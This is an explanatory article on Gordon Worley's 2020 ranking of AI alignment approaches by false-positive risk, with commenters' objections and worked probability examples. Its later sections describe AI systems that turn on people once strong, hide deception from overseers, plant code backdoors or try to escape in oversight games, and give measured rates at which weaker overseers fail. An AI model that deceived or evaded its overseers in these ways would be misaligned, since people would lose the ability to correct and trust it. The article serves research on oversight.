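# Gordon Worley's ranking of AI alignment approaches by their risk of false confidence

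## Gordon Worley's 2020 post and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that deals with building AI systems whose goals agree with people's. Researchers have proposed several broad approaches. Nobody can safely test them on an AI far more capable than its makers, so people have to judge them largely by argument, and they can judge wrongly. On 30 June 2020 Gordon Worley published "Comparing AI Alignment Approaches to Minimize False Positive Risk" on the Alignment Forum, a website for research in the field. He proposed ranking approaches by their risk of a false positive, in which people believe that an approach works, try it, and see it fail disastrously.

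Worley uses the idea to rank three approaches from safest to riskiest, but he writes that his "main goal here is to demonstrate the method". He says he is not trying to make a strong case for the ranking, although he personally believes part of it. He compares broad families of methods because he trusts his reasoning more at that level than on the details of specific proposals. He hoped others would repeat the exercise on specific proposals, and thought the post might become the first of a series.

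Gordon Worley signed earlier work as G Gordon Worley III and now posts as Gordon Seidoh Worley; his Effective Altruism Forum profile gives both names. The profile *G Gordon Worley III* on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists him as founder and director of research of the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute, which he has since described as dormant. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) makes a different argument about false confidence, that solving the safety problems company leaders can recognize may hasten the release of an AI whose less recognizable problems remain unsolved.

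The post drew almost no response. It also appears on LessWrong, a larger discussion forum, where it had 5 points (the net result of readers' votes) and no comments in a copy of the archive listing stored in April 2025. An alignment proposal that another user posted four days earlier had 72 points and 45 comments in the same listing. The replies worth reporting are therefore to two other things Worley wrote, his related 2018 paper *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* and a question thread in which he prepared the comparison.

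### Two ways to be wrong about an approach

Worley uses "alignment" to mean "caring about the same things". He avoids the usual phrase, "aligned with human interests", because it contains the word that needs explaining, and because he thinks caring is the human activity people have in mind when they ask for aligned AI. He accepts "interest", "purpose", "concern", "value" and "preference" as synonyms, as long as readers take them in their everyday senses and don't read "preference" as a technical term about choice.

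The terms false positive and false negative come from testing. A pregnancy test gives a false positive when it indicates a pregnancy that does not exist, and a false negative when it misses a real one. Worley applies the terms to people's judgements of alignment approaches, where a positive result is the judgement that an approach will work.

A false positive requires more than a mistaken verdict. People must think the approach will work and try it, and it must fail with an outcome at least as bad as if they had tried no intervention, or had not developed the technology at all. If reviewers approve a flawed scheme but nobody tries it, no false positive has occurred. The same is true if the scheme falls short of its aims but still leaves the world better off than either alternative would have.

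An attempt can be better than one of those two alternatives and worse than the other. Suppose a company is going to build a powerful AI in any case, and a flawed alignment method turns a certain catastrophe into a probable one. Using the method is better than building the AI without it, but may still be a disaster compared with never building the AI. Worley joins the two comparisons with "or", so on a literal reading it is enough for an approach to do badly on one of them.

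A false negative is an approach that would have worked but that people rule out and never try. They may think it would not work, find it too risky, or misjudge it in some other way. Worley's earlier definitions of both terms are looser. In those, a false positive is a research program that people pursue but that unexpectedly fails, and a false negative is one that they ignore but that would have succeeded.

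### What "false positive risk" measures

"False positive risk" could refer to at least three numbers. Suppose there are 100 alignment proposals, of which 10 are sound, and reviewers pass 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. For simplicity, suppose also that people try every proposal that passes, and that every unsound proposal they try fails disastrously.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
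|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers pass it | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Reviewers reject it | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the probability that an unsound proposal passes. Here, 9 of the 90 unsound proposals pass, so the rate is 10%. Because it measures only how reviewers judge unsound proposals, it stays at 10% however many sound proposals the pool contains.

Someone about to try a proposal that has passed will care more about the probability that it is unsound. Here that is 9 out of 18, or one half, but it depends heavily on how many proposals in the pool are sound. If 50 of the 100 were sound, the same reviewers would pass 45 sound proposals and 5 unsound ones, so only 10% of those that passed would be unsound. If just one were sound, about 92% of those that passed would be unsound.

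Statisticians already use Worley's phrase for this second figure. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, defines the false positive risk of an experiment as the probability that a statistically significant result is false. He calculates that, in a well-powered experiment, a result right at the usual threshold of p = 0.05 has a 26% chance of being false if the prior probability of a real effect was 50%, and a 76% chance if it was 10%. Huber (2026), in *Estimating the historical minimum false‐positive risk of statistically significant reported outcomes*, applies the term to trials in anaesthesia and pain medicine.

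Finally, there is the probability that a proposal picked at random from the whole pool is unsound and also passes. That is 9 out of 100, or 9%. One can reach it from either of the other figures:

P(unsound and passes) = P(unsound) × P(passes, given unsound) = 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09

P(unsound and passes) = P(passes) × P(unsound, given passes) = 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09

Worley's wording fits this joint probability best. The risk he describes is that people trust an intervention, they go ahead with it, and it fails with a bad enough outcome. He takes none of these events as given.

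The choice of reading can reverse a ranking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will come to trust approach A and try it, and a 20% chance that it fails if they do, for a joint risk of 10%. Approach B looks so unpromising that there is only a 5% chance people will try it, but it would fail 80% of the time, for a joint risk of 4%. B is safer by the joint measure, but anyone choosing which of the two to use should regard it as four times as dangerous. When Worley compares approaches, he refers to their "chance of failure", which is closer to the probability that matters to someone making that choice. He estimates none of these probabilities because he wants only an order, but ranking the approaches still requires choosing which probability to compare.

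### The three approaches

Worley's "high-level approaches" are groups of methods that seem to him more alike than different. He admits that he has no explicit principle for drawing the boundaries, and he does not claim that the three are a complete list. He leaves out at least one other approach, which is to build an AI that is aligned because it emulates how human brains function. He says he had not thought about it enough to include it.

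**Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA)** starts with an AI that people can work with. In the amplification step, people and the AI form a combined system that is more capable than the AI alone and, if things go well, better aligned. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI to match the combined system. They then repeat both steps with the new AI.

The idea comes from the researcher Paul Christiano. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed it for answering questions. For example, to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, a person splits the question into smaller ones, copies of the current AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then trains on the combined answers until it can produce similar ones unaided, which makes it a better assistant in the next round. At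 first its answers are random, so the person is in effect working alone. Once it has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use those answers to tackle slightly harder ones. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, because that standard is implicit in how the person divides the questions and combines the results.

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers. They point out that the experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real problems this way.

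Worley puts debate in the same family. In Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In an early experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. Given six pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time by itself and 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. Like amplification, debate uses AI systems to help a person through a hard question by way of easier ones. In amplification, an independent copy of the AI answers each easier question, whereas in debate the answers come from debaters rewarded in training for defending a side.

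Researchers now tend to discuss both under "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisor. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) lists them among the proposed solutions. Work on such methods continues, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

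**Ambitious value learning (AVL)** means building an AI that learns what humans want, mainly from their behaviour, and gives it to them.

Worley places existing research on inverse reinforcement learning here. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the system learns behaviour that earns it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers the reward from observed behaviour. For instance, it might observe which routes a driver takes and infer how the driver weighs time against tolls. Worley calls today's systems of this kind narrow value learners. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post Worley links to, explains how ambitious value learning goes further. Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning aims at imitation, which can at best match human performance. An ambitious value learner would learn a utility function, a numerical scoring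 of outcomes, that captures what humans care about. By pursuing it more capably than humans can, the system could make the world better for them than they could themselves.

*What is ambitious value learning?* treats ambitious value learning as an answer to the question of how one could define the behaviour one wants from an AI, given unlimited data and computing power. Worley uses the term more broadly, for a whole approach to alignment.

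**Normative embedded agency (NEA)**, Worley's own category, means building an AI whose decision rules themselves make it act in humanity's interests. The designers would give it a decision theory (a formal rule for choosing among actions) under which an agent that computed for long enough and in enough detail would in effect care about the same things as humans.

The closest existing work Worley can point to is the agent design research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe two strands of it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A "highly reliable" agent would dependably pursue its goals, even in situations its programmers never envisioned. To show why testing alone cannot establish this, they give the example of a search algorithm that was told to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a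 regular signal, but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. An "error-tolerant" agent would have no incentive to deceive or manipulate its operators, so they could still correct their mistakes in building it.

Soares and Fallenstein treat the choice of goals for such an agent as a separate problem. For those goals, Worley suggests something like coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to aim an AI at what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better.

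He concedes that NEA is "a bit of a straw category that no one is likely to try", and keeps it to illustrate his method. He likens it to how researchers might have approached alignment when AI was rule-based and written by hand. He expects MIRI's work to strengthen the other two approaches more than compete with them. Under the joint reading of false positive risk, an approach that no one is likely to try would have very little risk, so his comparison of NEA with the others makes sense only as a claim about what would happen if people adopted it.

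## Deciding which mistake matters more

Stricter reviewing reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In the earlier example, reviewers passed 9 of the 10 sound proposals and 9 of the 90 unsound ones. Suppose stricter reviewers would pass 5 of the sound proposals and 1 of the unsound ones. Five-sixths of the proposals that passed would then be sound, instead of half, but the reviewers would reject 5 sound proposals instead of 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to try an unsound approach than to reject a sound one.

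In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, which he first posted in July 2018 and revised in August 2019, Worley argued that wrongly trusting an alignment approach is far worse than wrongly rejecting one. His 2020 post uses the paper's method to compare approaches.

### Why Worley prefers false negatives

The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Worley expects superintelligent AGI to bring either massive benefits or an existential catastrophe, with little in between. He reasons that rejecting an alignment scheme that would have worked (a false negative) delays safe AGI, which is a comparatively small loss, while trusting a scheme that does not work (a false positive) leads to an "astronomically large" one. He concludes that, all else equal, researchers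 should accept more false negatives to get fewer false positives.

Worley held to this when he posted part of the paper for comment in *RFC: Mental phenomena in AGI alignment* (2018). One reader thought the main risk was wasting effort on strategies that would not suit the AI people eventually built. Worley replied that he would rather waste effort than spend it on something with "a higher chance of killing us".

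In a March 2020 summary of the paper, Worley wrote that it would be better still to make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but that such improvements are hard to find and eventually run out. At that point, which he calls the frontier, people can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Researchers can act on the preference by trying fewer ideas they think unlikely to work. They can also make a scheme depend on fewer assumptions. If a scheme works only when five independent assumptions all hold, and each has a 90% chance of being true, it has about a 59% chance of working. With three such assumptions, the chance is about 73%.

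However, some assumptions cannot be removed. Worley attributes this to epistemic circularity, the problem that nobody can know anything reliably without already having some reliable knowledge. Since nobody can properly assess how likely these basic assumptions are to be true, he proposes choosing among them by their consequences. His method is to suppose that each assumption is false, work out what would happen to an AI whose design relies on it, and adopt the assumption with the least risk of a false positive. He applies this method to two cases.

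### Whether there are moral facts

An AI that serves many people needs a rule for resolving conflicts between the things they want. It also needs assumptions to work out what they want, because behaviour alone doesn't show this. Someone who makes a bad chess move might be trying to win and playing poorly, or might be trying to lose. Moral facts, which would be true statements about what people ought to do, could supply the missing rules. Realists believe that moral facts exist, anti-realists deny it, and skeptics, in Worley's sense, leave the question open.

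Worley illustrates the harm of wrongly assuming moral realism with Alice, who wants to be the only person eating cake, and Bob, who wants to be the only person eating pie. Alice prefers cake to pie and Bob prefers pie to cake, so an AI could easily satisfy both. But suppose there are no moral facts, and the AI wrongly takes the Golden Rule ("do unto others as you would have them do unto you") to be one. It may reason that since Alice wants others not to eat cake, she does not really want cake either. If it reasons the same way about Bob and pie, both are worse off than if it had followed their preferences.

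Now suppose that the Golden Rule is a moral fact and that the AI denies that there are any moral facts. Alice and Bob both value fairness, so the AI adopts fairness as its rule. Alice would like pie and Bob would like cake. Letting both of them eat both would be fair, and so would letting neither eat either. Only the second option agrees with the Golden Rule, and the AI has no reason to choose it. The AI will sometimes go wrong, but less badly than one that wrongly believes in moral facts, because it follows human values that the moral fact has shaped.

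A skeptical AI could begin with fairness and switch to the Golden Rule if it found evidence for that rule. Worley therefore ranks skepticism as safest, then anti-realism, then realism. The drawback is that skepticism is a less direct route to aligned AI than whichever of the other two assumptions is correct.

The example favours the skeptic partly because Worley lets the skeptical AI learn, while the realist AI keeps a false belief even when the two people in front of it plainly want something else. A realist AI that held its particular moral beliefs tentatively would do less damage.

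In a 2018 draft of this argument, *RFC: Meta-ethical uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley compared only realism and anti-realism, and recommended anti-realism. He switched to skepticism once he added it to the comparison, which shows that the method can find only the safest of the options considered. A commenter on the draft asked how an AI could follow a rule never to treat anything as a moral fact without treating that rule as one. Worley answered that the rule was for the designers, whose scheme should not depend on moral facts, whatever the AI came to believe. In the finished paper, he recommends skepticism both to researchers and for the AGI they design.

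### Machine minds and Goodhart's curse

The second case is whether AGI will have a mind, by which Worley means that it will be conscious. If developers assume that it will not, they can work only on its algorithms and behaviour, and their methods should work equally well if it turns out to have a mind. Assuming that it will have one lets them also use what Worley calls philosophical methods, which engage with how the AGI understands the world and what it values, but these would probably fail on an AGI without a mind. It is therefore safer, by the test he used for moral facts, to assume that AGI will be mindless.

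Worley nevertheless recommends the opposite, because of Goodhart's curse. This is the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the way a measure tends to diverge from what it was meant to track when it is strongly optimized. It combines two older observations. The first is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In colonial Hanoi, for example, the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

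The other observation, the optimizer's curse, is that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if no one cheats. Suppose ten projects are equally good, and someone estimates the value of each, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 10 points. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be about 15 points too high.

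Developers who keep whichever changes make an AI seem better aligned are selecting for apparent alignment, which may differ from actual alignment. An AI that infers human values from behaviour selects the model that best fits the behaviour, which may be wrong. Worley concludes that both methods will reliably produce AGI that diverges from human values. Worley therefore argues that researchers should accept the greater false positive risk of assuming that AGI has a mind, because the alternative is unlikely to work at all.

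Comments on the 2018 draft showed how much this reversal assumes. Michaël Trazzi pointed out the unstated assumption that philosophical methods are more likely to produce an aligned AGI than algorithmic or behavioural ones, and Worley agreed that he was assuming this. A reader posting as cousin_it doubted that methods requiring a mind exist. cousin_it argued that the two papers Worley cited as examples use words such as "values" for pieces of mathematics, and would apply equally to a simple program that searches for a pattern with some specified property. Worley replied that he had given philosophical methods the same starting probability as any other class of methods, then presented evidence against the others. But this reasoning favours methods that are too undeveloped to have shown their faults. Worley also does not explain why philosophical methods would escape Goodhart's curse. People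 would still have to judge from some outward sign whether their engagement with the AGI's mind had succeeded, and they could end up selecting for that sign.

Worley treats Goodhart's curse as a separate consideration that outweighs false positive risk, but when developers mistake a misaligned AI for an aligned one, that is a false positive. His first comparison, made "all else equal," counted only the failures that a wrong assumption about minds would cause. It left out the failures that would occur even if the assumption were right, which he considers the larger danger.

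### How likely success has to be

Worley does not say how sure people should be of an approach before they try it, but a short calculation can. Let p be the chance that the approach succeeds if people try it. Let success be worth G, let a catastrophe cost L, and let waiting be worth W. On average, trying is worth pG − (1 − p)L, so it is better than waiting if

pG − (1 − p)L > W

Adding L to both sides gives p(G + L) > W + L, and therefore

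p > (W + L) / (G + L)

For illustration, let G = 1, L = 100 and W = 0. Then p must exceed 100/101, or about 99%. Of the proposals that passed the stricter reviewers, five in six were sound, or about 83%, which is far too low. If a catastrophe were only as bad as success is good, so that L = 1, p would only have to exceed 50%.

A high value of waiting also raises the threshold. When Worley describes a false negative as only a delay, he is in effect setting W close to G, since people who wait will get safe AGI a little later. With G = 1, L = 1 and W = 0.99, p must exceed 99.5%, even though the catastrophe is now only a hundredth as bad as before. His caution can therefore rest either on the belief that a catastrophe would be vastly worse than success would be good or on the belief that waiting is safe. Commenters on his posts disputed the second belief.

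### If someone else will build it

One commenter on the 2018 preprint observed that the most obvious way to avoid false positives is not to create AI at all. The commenter thought this would be the right answer in any other field, since no commission would approve a reactor with an unmeasurable chance of catastrophic failure. But if nobody builds an aligned AI and uses it to stop the race, somebody will eventually build an unsafe one. On this view, the only real need for aligned AI is to stop other AI projects, and people should ask whether safer tools could do that.

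The commenter was evidently Alexey Turchin, who said he had just explored one such tool, a worldwide policing system run by AI with limited abilities. Turchin proposes this system in *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) and calls it "dangerous but realistic". *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes measures that make one AI safe from measures that affect every AI anyone might build. Rejecting a doubtful alignment approach is a decision about one AI and does not affect the others.

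Worley has an answer to the suggestion of never building AI, because he assumes that someone will build AGI eventually. But if AGI is coming anyway, and will turn out either very well or very badly, then waiting only changes who builds it and when, and can't be treated as a safe third outcome.

A commenter on the 2020 summary drew the consequence that the size of the payoff is irrelevant to the best strategy. Suppose that someone else will certainly build AGI if the first group waits, and will succeed with probability q. Waiting is then worth W = qG − (1 − q)L = q(G + L) − L, and putting this into the threshold gives

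(W + L) / (G + L) = q(G + L) / (G + L) = q

The first group should go ahead if p is greater than q. The size of the catastrophe cancels out because both choices lead to the same two possible outcomes and differ only in how likely each is.

If another builder is likely but not certain, the threshold lies between the two earlier answers. If b is the chance that someone else builds AGI, and a world without AGI is worth 0, the threshold is the average of those answers weighted by b, or bq + (1 − b)L/(G + L). The table uses the same illustrative values as before, G = 1 and L = 100, and a 20% chance that the other builder succeeds.

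| Chance that someone else builds AGI | Value of waiting | Chance of success needed to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 10% | −8.0 | 91% |
| 50% | −39.9 | 60% |
| 90% | −71.8 | 28% |
| 100% | −79.8 | 20% |

A larger catastrophe barely changes these figures. If there is a 50% chance that someone else will build AGI, the threshold stays below 60% however large L becomes. The figures depend most on whether anyone else will build AGI and how well they would do it.

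The rule sometimes favours waiting. The commenter imagined a research programme with a 1% chance of producing a friendly AI within ten years, a 1% chance of producing an unfriendly one, and a 98% chance of producing nothing. Any AI it produced would be equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, so the programme is a bad idea if a friendly AI would probably arrive in fifteen years anyway, but may be a good one if an unfriendly AI probably would. The "someone else" can also be the same researchers after more work, and q is then their later chance of success. This reasoning assumes that the first AGI settles the outcome. If a successful one could not prevent a later disaster, going ahead would be worth less than the formula implies.

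Worley's reply did not address this argument. The commenter had also suggested that competent researchers could usually tell in advance whether a design was safe, and Worley took the comment to be mainly about how much people can still learn. He answered that people should mostly reason as if they were already at the frontier, without expecting discoveries that would reduce both errors at once. That is a fair response to the suggestion about researchers, but people at the frontier still have to decide how many sound approaches to give up for each unsound one they avoid, and that depends on what will happen if they wait.

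Worley had come closer to answering this objection in the comments on an earlier outline of the same idea. A commenter argued that an AI with a 50% chance of a good outcome is better than one with a 99% chance that takes longer, if someone else will build a disastrous AI in the meantime. Worley accepted that such a race might make caution untenable. He said he had written "all else equal" for that reason, and that he thought it was partly the job of AI policy to identify those races. His reply concedes the objection, because it means his preference for false negatives holds only where people can safely wait, and the paper gives no way to tell whether they can.

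The concession matters more for deciding whether to try any approach at all than for choosing between two that are both available now. In the formula, a higher p makes an approach more worth trying, whatever the values of G, L and W, so the approach more likely to succeed is the better choice even in a race.

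## Comparing three approaches pair by pair

To rank the approaches, Worley must first list how each could fail after people come to trust it. He keeps the lists short because he expects most Alignment Forum readers to agree with them.

### How each approach could fail

With IDA, people might not put enough pressure on the combined human-AI system to make the next AI better aligned. They might be unable to control that system while they work with it. Competing incentives might also lead them to prefer a less aligned AI. Worley worries more generally that people cannot express what they care about through their actions well enough to constrain the AI. It might then make a "treacherous turn", cooperating while it is weak and turning on people once it is strong.

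AVL needs a rule for inferring values from behaviour, and there may be no rule that works for every person. Behaviour, brain scans and people's own reports may contain too little information about what humanity wants. The AI may also overfit, accounting for everything it has observed but misjudging what people would want in new situations.

With NEA, researchers might fail to find a decision theory that makes an agent share human concerns, perhaps because none exists. They might think they have found one and be wrong. They might also be unable to check their progress, because they would be setting an AI's starting conditions and hoping to hit a small target many steps later.

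Some of these are not false positives by Worley's own definition. If researchers know they have not found a suitable decision theory, nobody tries one and no disaster follows. Lacking a rule for learning values is equally harmless until someone mistakes a bad rule for a good one. The risk of a false positive depends on both how hard the problem is and how easily people could be fooled, and the lists mostly describe how hard the problem is.

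### The three comparisons

Worley looks for dominance arguments, which would show that one approach's risks necessarily exceed another's without anyone having to estimate them. He offers three comparisons:

- risk(AVL) < risk(IDA). For IDA to work, he writes, an AI must infer what humans care about from observing them, so IDA has all of AVL's risks. It adds the risk that the AI will also optimize for other things as it becomes more capable with each round. He calls IDA "strictly riskier".
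- risk(IDA) < risk(NEA). IDA moves in small steps, and people can stop and check before the AI becomes too powerful to control. NEA may offer no such opportunities, so its designers have to predict a longer chain of outcomes in advance.
- risk(AVL) < risk(NEA). AVL needs a rule for learning values, whereas NEA needs rules for every kind of decision. That amounts to "writing a larger program", with more places for something to go wrong.

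The result is that AVL is safest, then IDA, then NEA.

Worley includes the comparison of AVL with NEA, even though its result follows from the other two, to make sure that his arguments are consistent. If he had found NEA safer than AVL, that result would have contradicted the other two, and at least one argument would have had to be wrong.

Passing this test is weak evidence that the arguments are right. Three comparisons with two possible results each can come out in eight ways, and only two of those are circular, so deciding each comparison by coin toss would give a consistent ranking 75% of the time. The test also cannot detect a mistake about AVL and IDA. If IDA were safer than AVL, and both were safer than NEA, the order would be IDA, AVL, NEA, which is also consistent.

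Worley also judges each pair by a different standard: which risks the approaches share, whether people can check along the way, and how much people must specify. Judging all three approaches by one standard could produce a different order. IDA does well at letting people check along the way, and arguably at limiting how much they must specify, because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good.

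### Giving IDA credit for its checks

Worley relies on IDA's checks when he compares it with NEA, but ignores them when he compares it with AVL. Suppose that the risk the two approaches share is 30%, so that AVL fails 30% of the time, and that IDA independently adds a risk of 10%. Without checks, IDA's chance of failing is

1 − (0.70 × 0.90) = 0.37

or 37%, which agrees with Worley's order. If checks stop half of these failures before they do serious harm, the figure falls to 18.5%, and IDA is safer than AVL. With these numbers the checks don't have to be very good. IDA becomes safer as soon as they stop more than 7/37 of its failures, or about 19%.

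Worley could reply that people can check a value learner too. If checks also stopped half of AVL's failures, its risk would fall to 15% and it would again be the safer approach. But he does not argue that AVL allows checks as good as IDA's, so the comparison is incomplete.

The additional risks he assigns to IDA may not be unique to it either. Incentives that lead people to prefer a less aligned AI could affect the developers of a value learner just as much, and a value learner could be just as prone to optimizing for something unintended as it becomes more capable.

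His comparison of IDA with NEA has a different gap. Checks make IDA safer than it would be without them, but not necessarily safer than NEA. If IDA would fail 50% of the time without checks and the checks stop a tenth of those failures, it still fails 45% of the time, more often than an NEA design that fails 40% of the time.

### Whether IDA has to learn human values

Christiano, who devised IDA, disputes the premise that it must infer what humans care about. In an online exchange about amplification, he wrote that his scheme has no "explicit dependence" on human values. He aims for a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction from people and helps them correct it.

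A corrigible AI may still guess what its user values, but Christiano wants it to ask what it should do given that guess, rather than which behaviour scores best by that guess. An assistant that guesses its user would enjoy a beach holiday could book the best beach it can find, but if it asks what it should do, knowing that it might be wrong, it has a reason to check with the user first.

Christiano's questioner replied that the AI would still need some way to represent people's values. Whatever it improvised might work less well than the abilities humans are born with and learn, and it might fail to improve or even get worse. Christiano accepted that the AI would begin with informal ideas of value, as people do, but said it could admit ignorance or hand the question to some other process. The questioner doubted that it would know when to do so. Christiano answered that an AI would already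 have to be sophisticated enough to avoid catastrophic overconfidence if it behaved reasonably in the short run.

He did not claim that IDA preserves alignment automatically. He noted that an organization of aligned agents can itself be unaligned, and he was not sure that an AI could remain corrigible through the whole process. Another critic of amplification argued that ordinary training would leave unintended quirks in the first AI, which would distort what it passed on to its successors.

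If Christiano is right, IDA needs less knowledge of human values than AVL does, and people have a better chance of correcting its mistakes. The two approaches would then face the same kind of risk to different degrees. In the example, if IDA's risk from misunderstanding people's values were 20% instead of 30%, its total risk would be 28% even without checks, which is below AVL's. If its additional risk were also 15% instead of 10%, the total would be 32% and AVL would be safer. Choosing between them would require estimating these risks, which the dominance argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

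### Worley's own doubts about value learning

The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, in which Worley argued that Goodhart's curse makes attempts to learn values from behaviour fail. In another post, *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, he named the methods he expected to fail this way, including inverse reinforcement learning and a cooperative version of it. His 2020 post presents the cooperative version as a step towards AVL.

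He expected debate to fail too, along with HCH, an idealized form of amplification in which people answer questions by consulting a vast tree of other people. But he added that both might avoid Goodhart's curse if researchers designed them carefully, and he didn't say the same of inverse reinforcement learning. Since his 2020 post puts both HCH and debate in the IDA family, he had allowed that some forms of IDA might avoid the curse, but had not allowed this for AVL. That does not fit well with the view that IDA is strictly riskier.

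The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a ranking can put AVL first even if all three approaches would almost certainly fail. Some commenters also thought Worley overrated the curse. One pointed out that choosing the option with the highest estimate usually leads to disappointment, but still works better on average than not trying to pick the best. Worley replied that the errors compound when each choice builds on earlier ones.

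Another commenter suggested that HCH might leave more room for correction than other designs. Worley answered that people can correct an AI only if it improves slowly enough for them to think and intervene, and he expected AI to improve too quickly for people to notice and correct a deviation. That would explain why he gives IDA no credit for checks when he compares it with AVL, but it would also remove his reason for ranking IDA above NEA. If people do have time to check, IDA should get credit for checks in both comparisons.

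### The dispute over the third approach

On 16 June 2020, two weeks before he published the ranking, Worley asked other forum users what they saw as the high-level approaches to alignment. His own provisional list had IDA, inverse reinforcement learning and the "Decision Theorized Agent", an AI whose decision theory would lead it to make choices aligned with human interests.

Richard Ngo suspected that nobody was pursuing the last of these. He had the impression that researchers at MIRI, whose work Worley had in mind, studied decision theory because it is basic to understanding AI, rather than to make an AI serve people. Ben Pace observed that every agent has a decision theory, so having one does not make an approach distinctive. He said MIRI was doing science rather than engineering at that stage, trying to become less confused about basic concepts before working out how to build an AI.

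Rob Bensinger agreed with both of them and suggested other ways to distinguish approaches. One was whether the AI has to model humans. Not modeling them removes many risks but limits what the AI can learn about human values. He also asked how much an approach lets researchers understand what happens inside the AI, and whether the aim is an AI for particular tasks or one that pursues open-ended goals.

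Worley defended the category as a descendant of "seed AI", an older idea of an initial system that improves itself. Pace thought the term fitted iterated amplification just as well. Worley then changed "Decision Theorized Agent" to "Embedded Agency" and inverse reinforcement learning to "Ambitious Value Learning", and added brain emulation. By the time he published the post, the disputed category had become Normative Embedded Agency.

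The new name did not resolve the objection, and Worley concedes that NEA is "a bit of a straw category". Two of the three comparisons are between a real approach and NEA, which nobody proposes. Only the comparison of AVL with IDA, which has the most problems, could affect what researchers do.

### Hubinger's four criteria

Someone in the June thread recommended a survey that Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, had finished the month before. Worley had already reread it, and said that it explained individual proposals well but did not help him to group them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed each proposal on four criteria:

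| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would people like an AI that really pursued the objective it was trained on? |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce an AI that pursues that objective? |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team that is ahead afford this way of training without losing its lead? |
| Performance competitiveness | Would the resulting AI do the jobs people want advanced AI for? |

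Worley asks only how an approach could mislead people and fail. By that standard, few approaches would rank above doing nothing. Hubinger accepts that doing nothing cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but he rejects it as a proposal because it would not change what happens to the world. His two questions about competitiveness are meant to exclude proposals that are safe but useless.

Hubinger distinguishes inner from outer alignment and asks about inner alignment for every proposal, but Worley leaves it out of his risks for AVL. All three of those risks concern whether the AI can work out the right values, and none is that training will produce an AI that pursues something else. Worley does count a similar risk against IDA.

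One of the 11 proposals is close to the version of IDA that Worley has in mind. Developers train a model to imitate a person who has access to that same model. Each time they update what it imitates, a person inspects the model for deception with help from an earlier version, so the overseer is always at least as strong as the systems that the model was trained to imitate.

Hubinger gives two reasons why this may not be enough. The model may become stronger than what it imitates, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same work. And even a stronger overseer may miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. The inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, since a deceptive model may start hiding the evidence.

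### How often overseers catch stronger systems

Worley had no measurements of how well such checks work. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this by having AI models oversee one another in four games. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, a group tries to find a hidden enemy among its members. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

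From the results they estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where each AI that passes becomes the overseer of a stronger one. They measured strength by Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time. If the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

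More steps do not always help. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Take one of their examples, in which the final AI is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability but only 300 points ahead in the game itself. Each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at both overseeing and evading oversight. At equal general ability, the overseer therefore has a 200-point advantage. With n equal steps, the AI under inspection is 500/n − 200 points ahead of its overseer at each step, and the chance of success is

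[1 / (1 + 10^((500/n − 200)/400))]^n

This gives about 15% for one step, 18% for two, 16% for three and 14% for four. Smaller steps make each inspection easier but require more inspections. If the AI under inspection has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best.

Worley treats each check as another chance to stop, which is right if a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. Three independent checks that each have a 50% chance of catching the same flaw will catch it 87.5% of the time. But in IDA, a misaligned AI that passes inspection helps inspect the next one. If oversight has to succeed at all three stages, with a 50% chance at each, it succeeds only 12.5% of the time.

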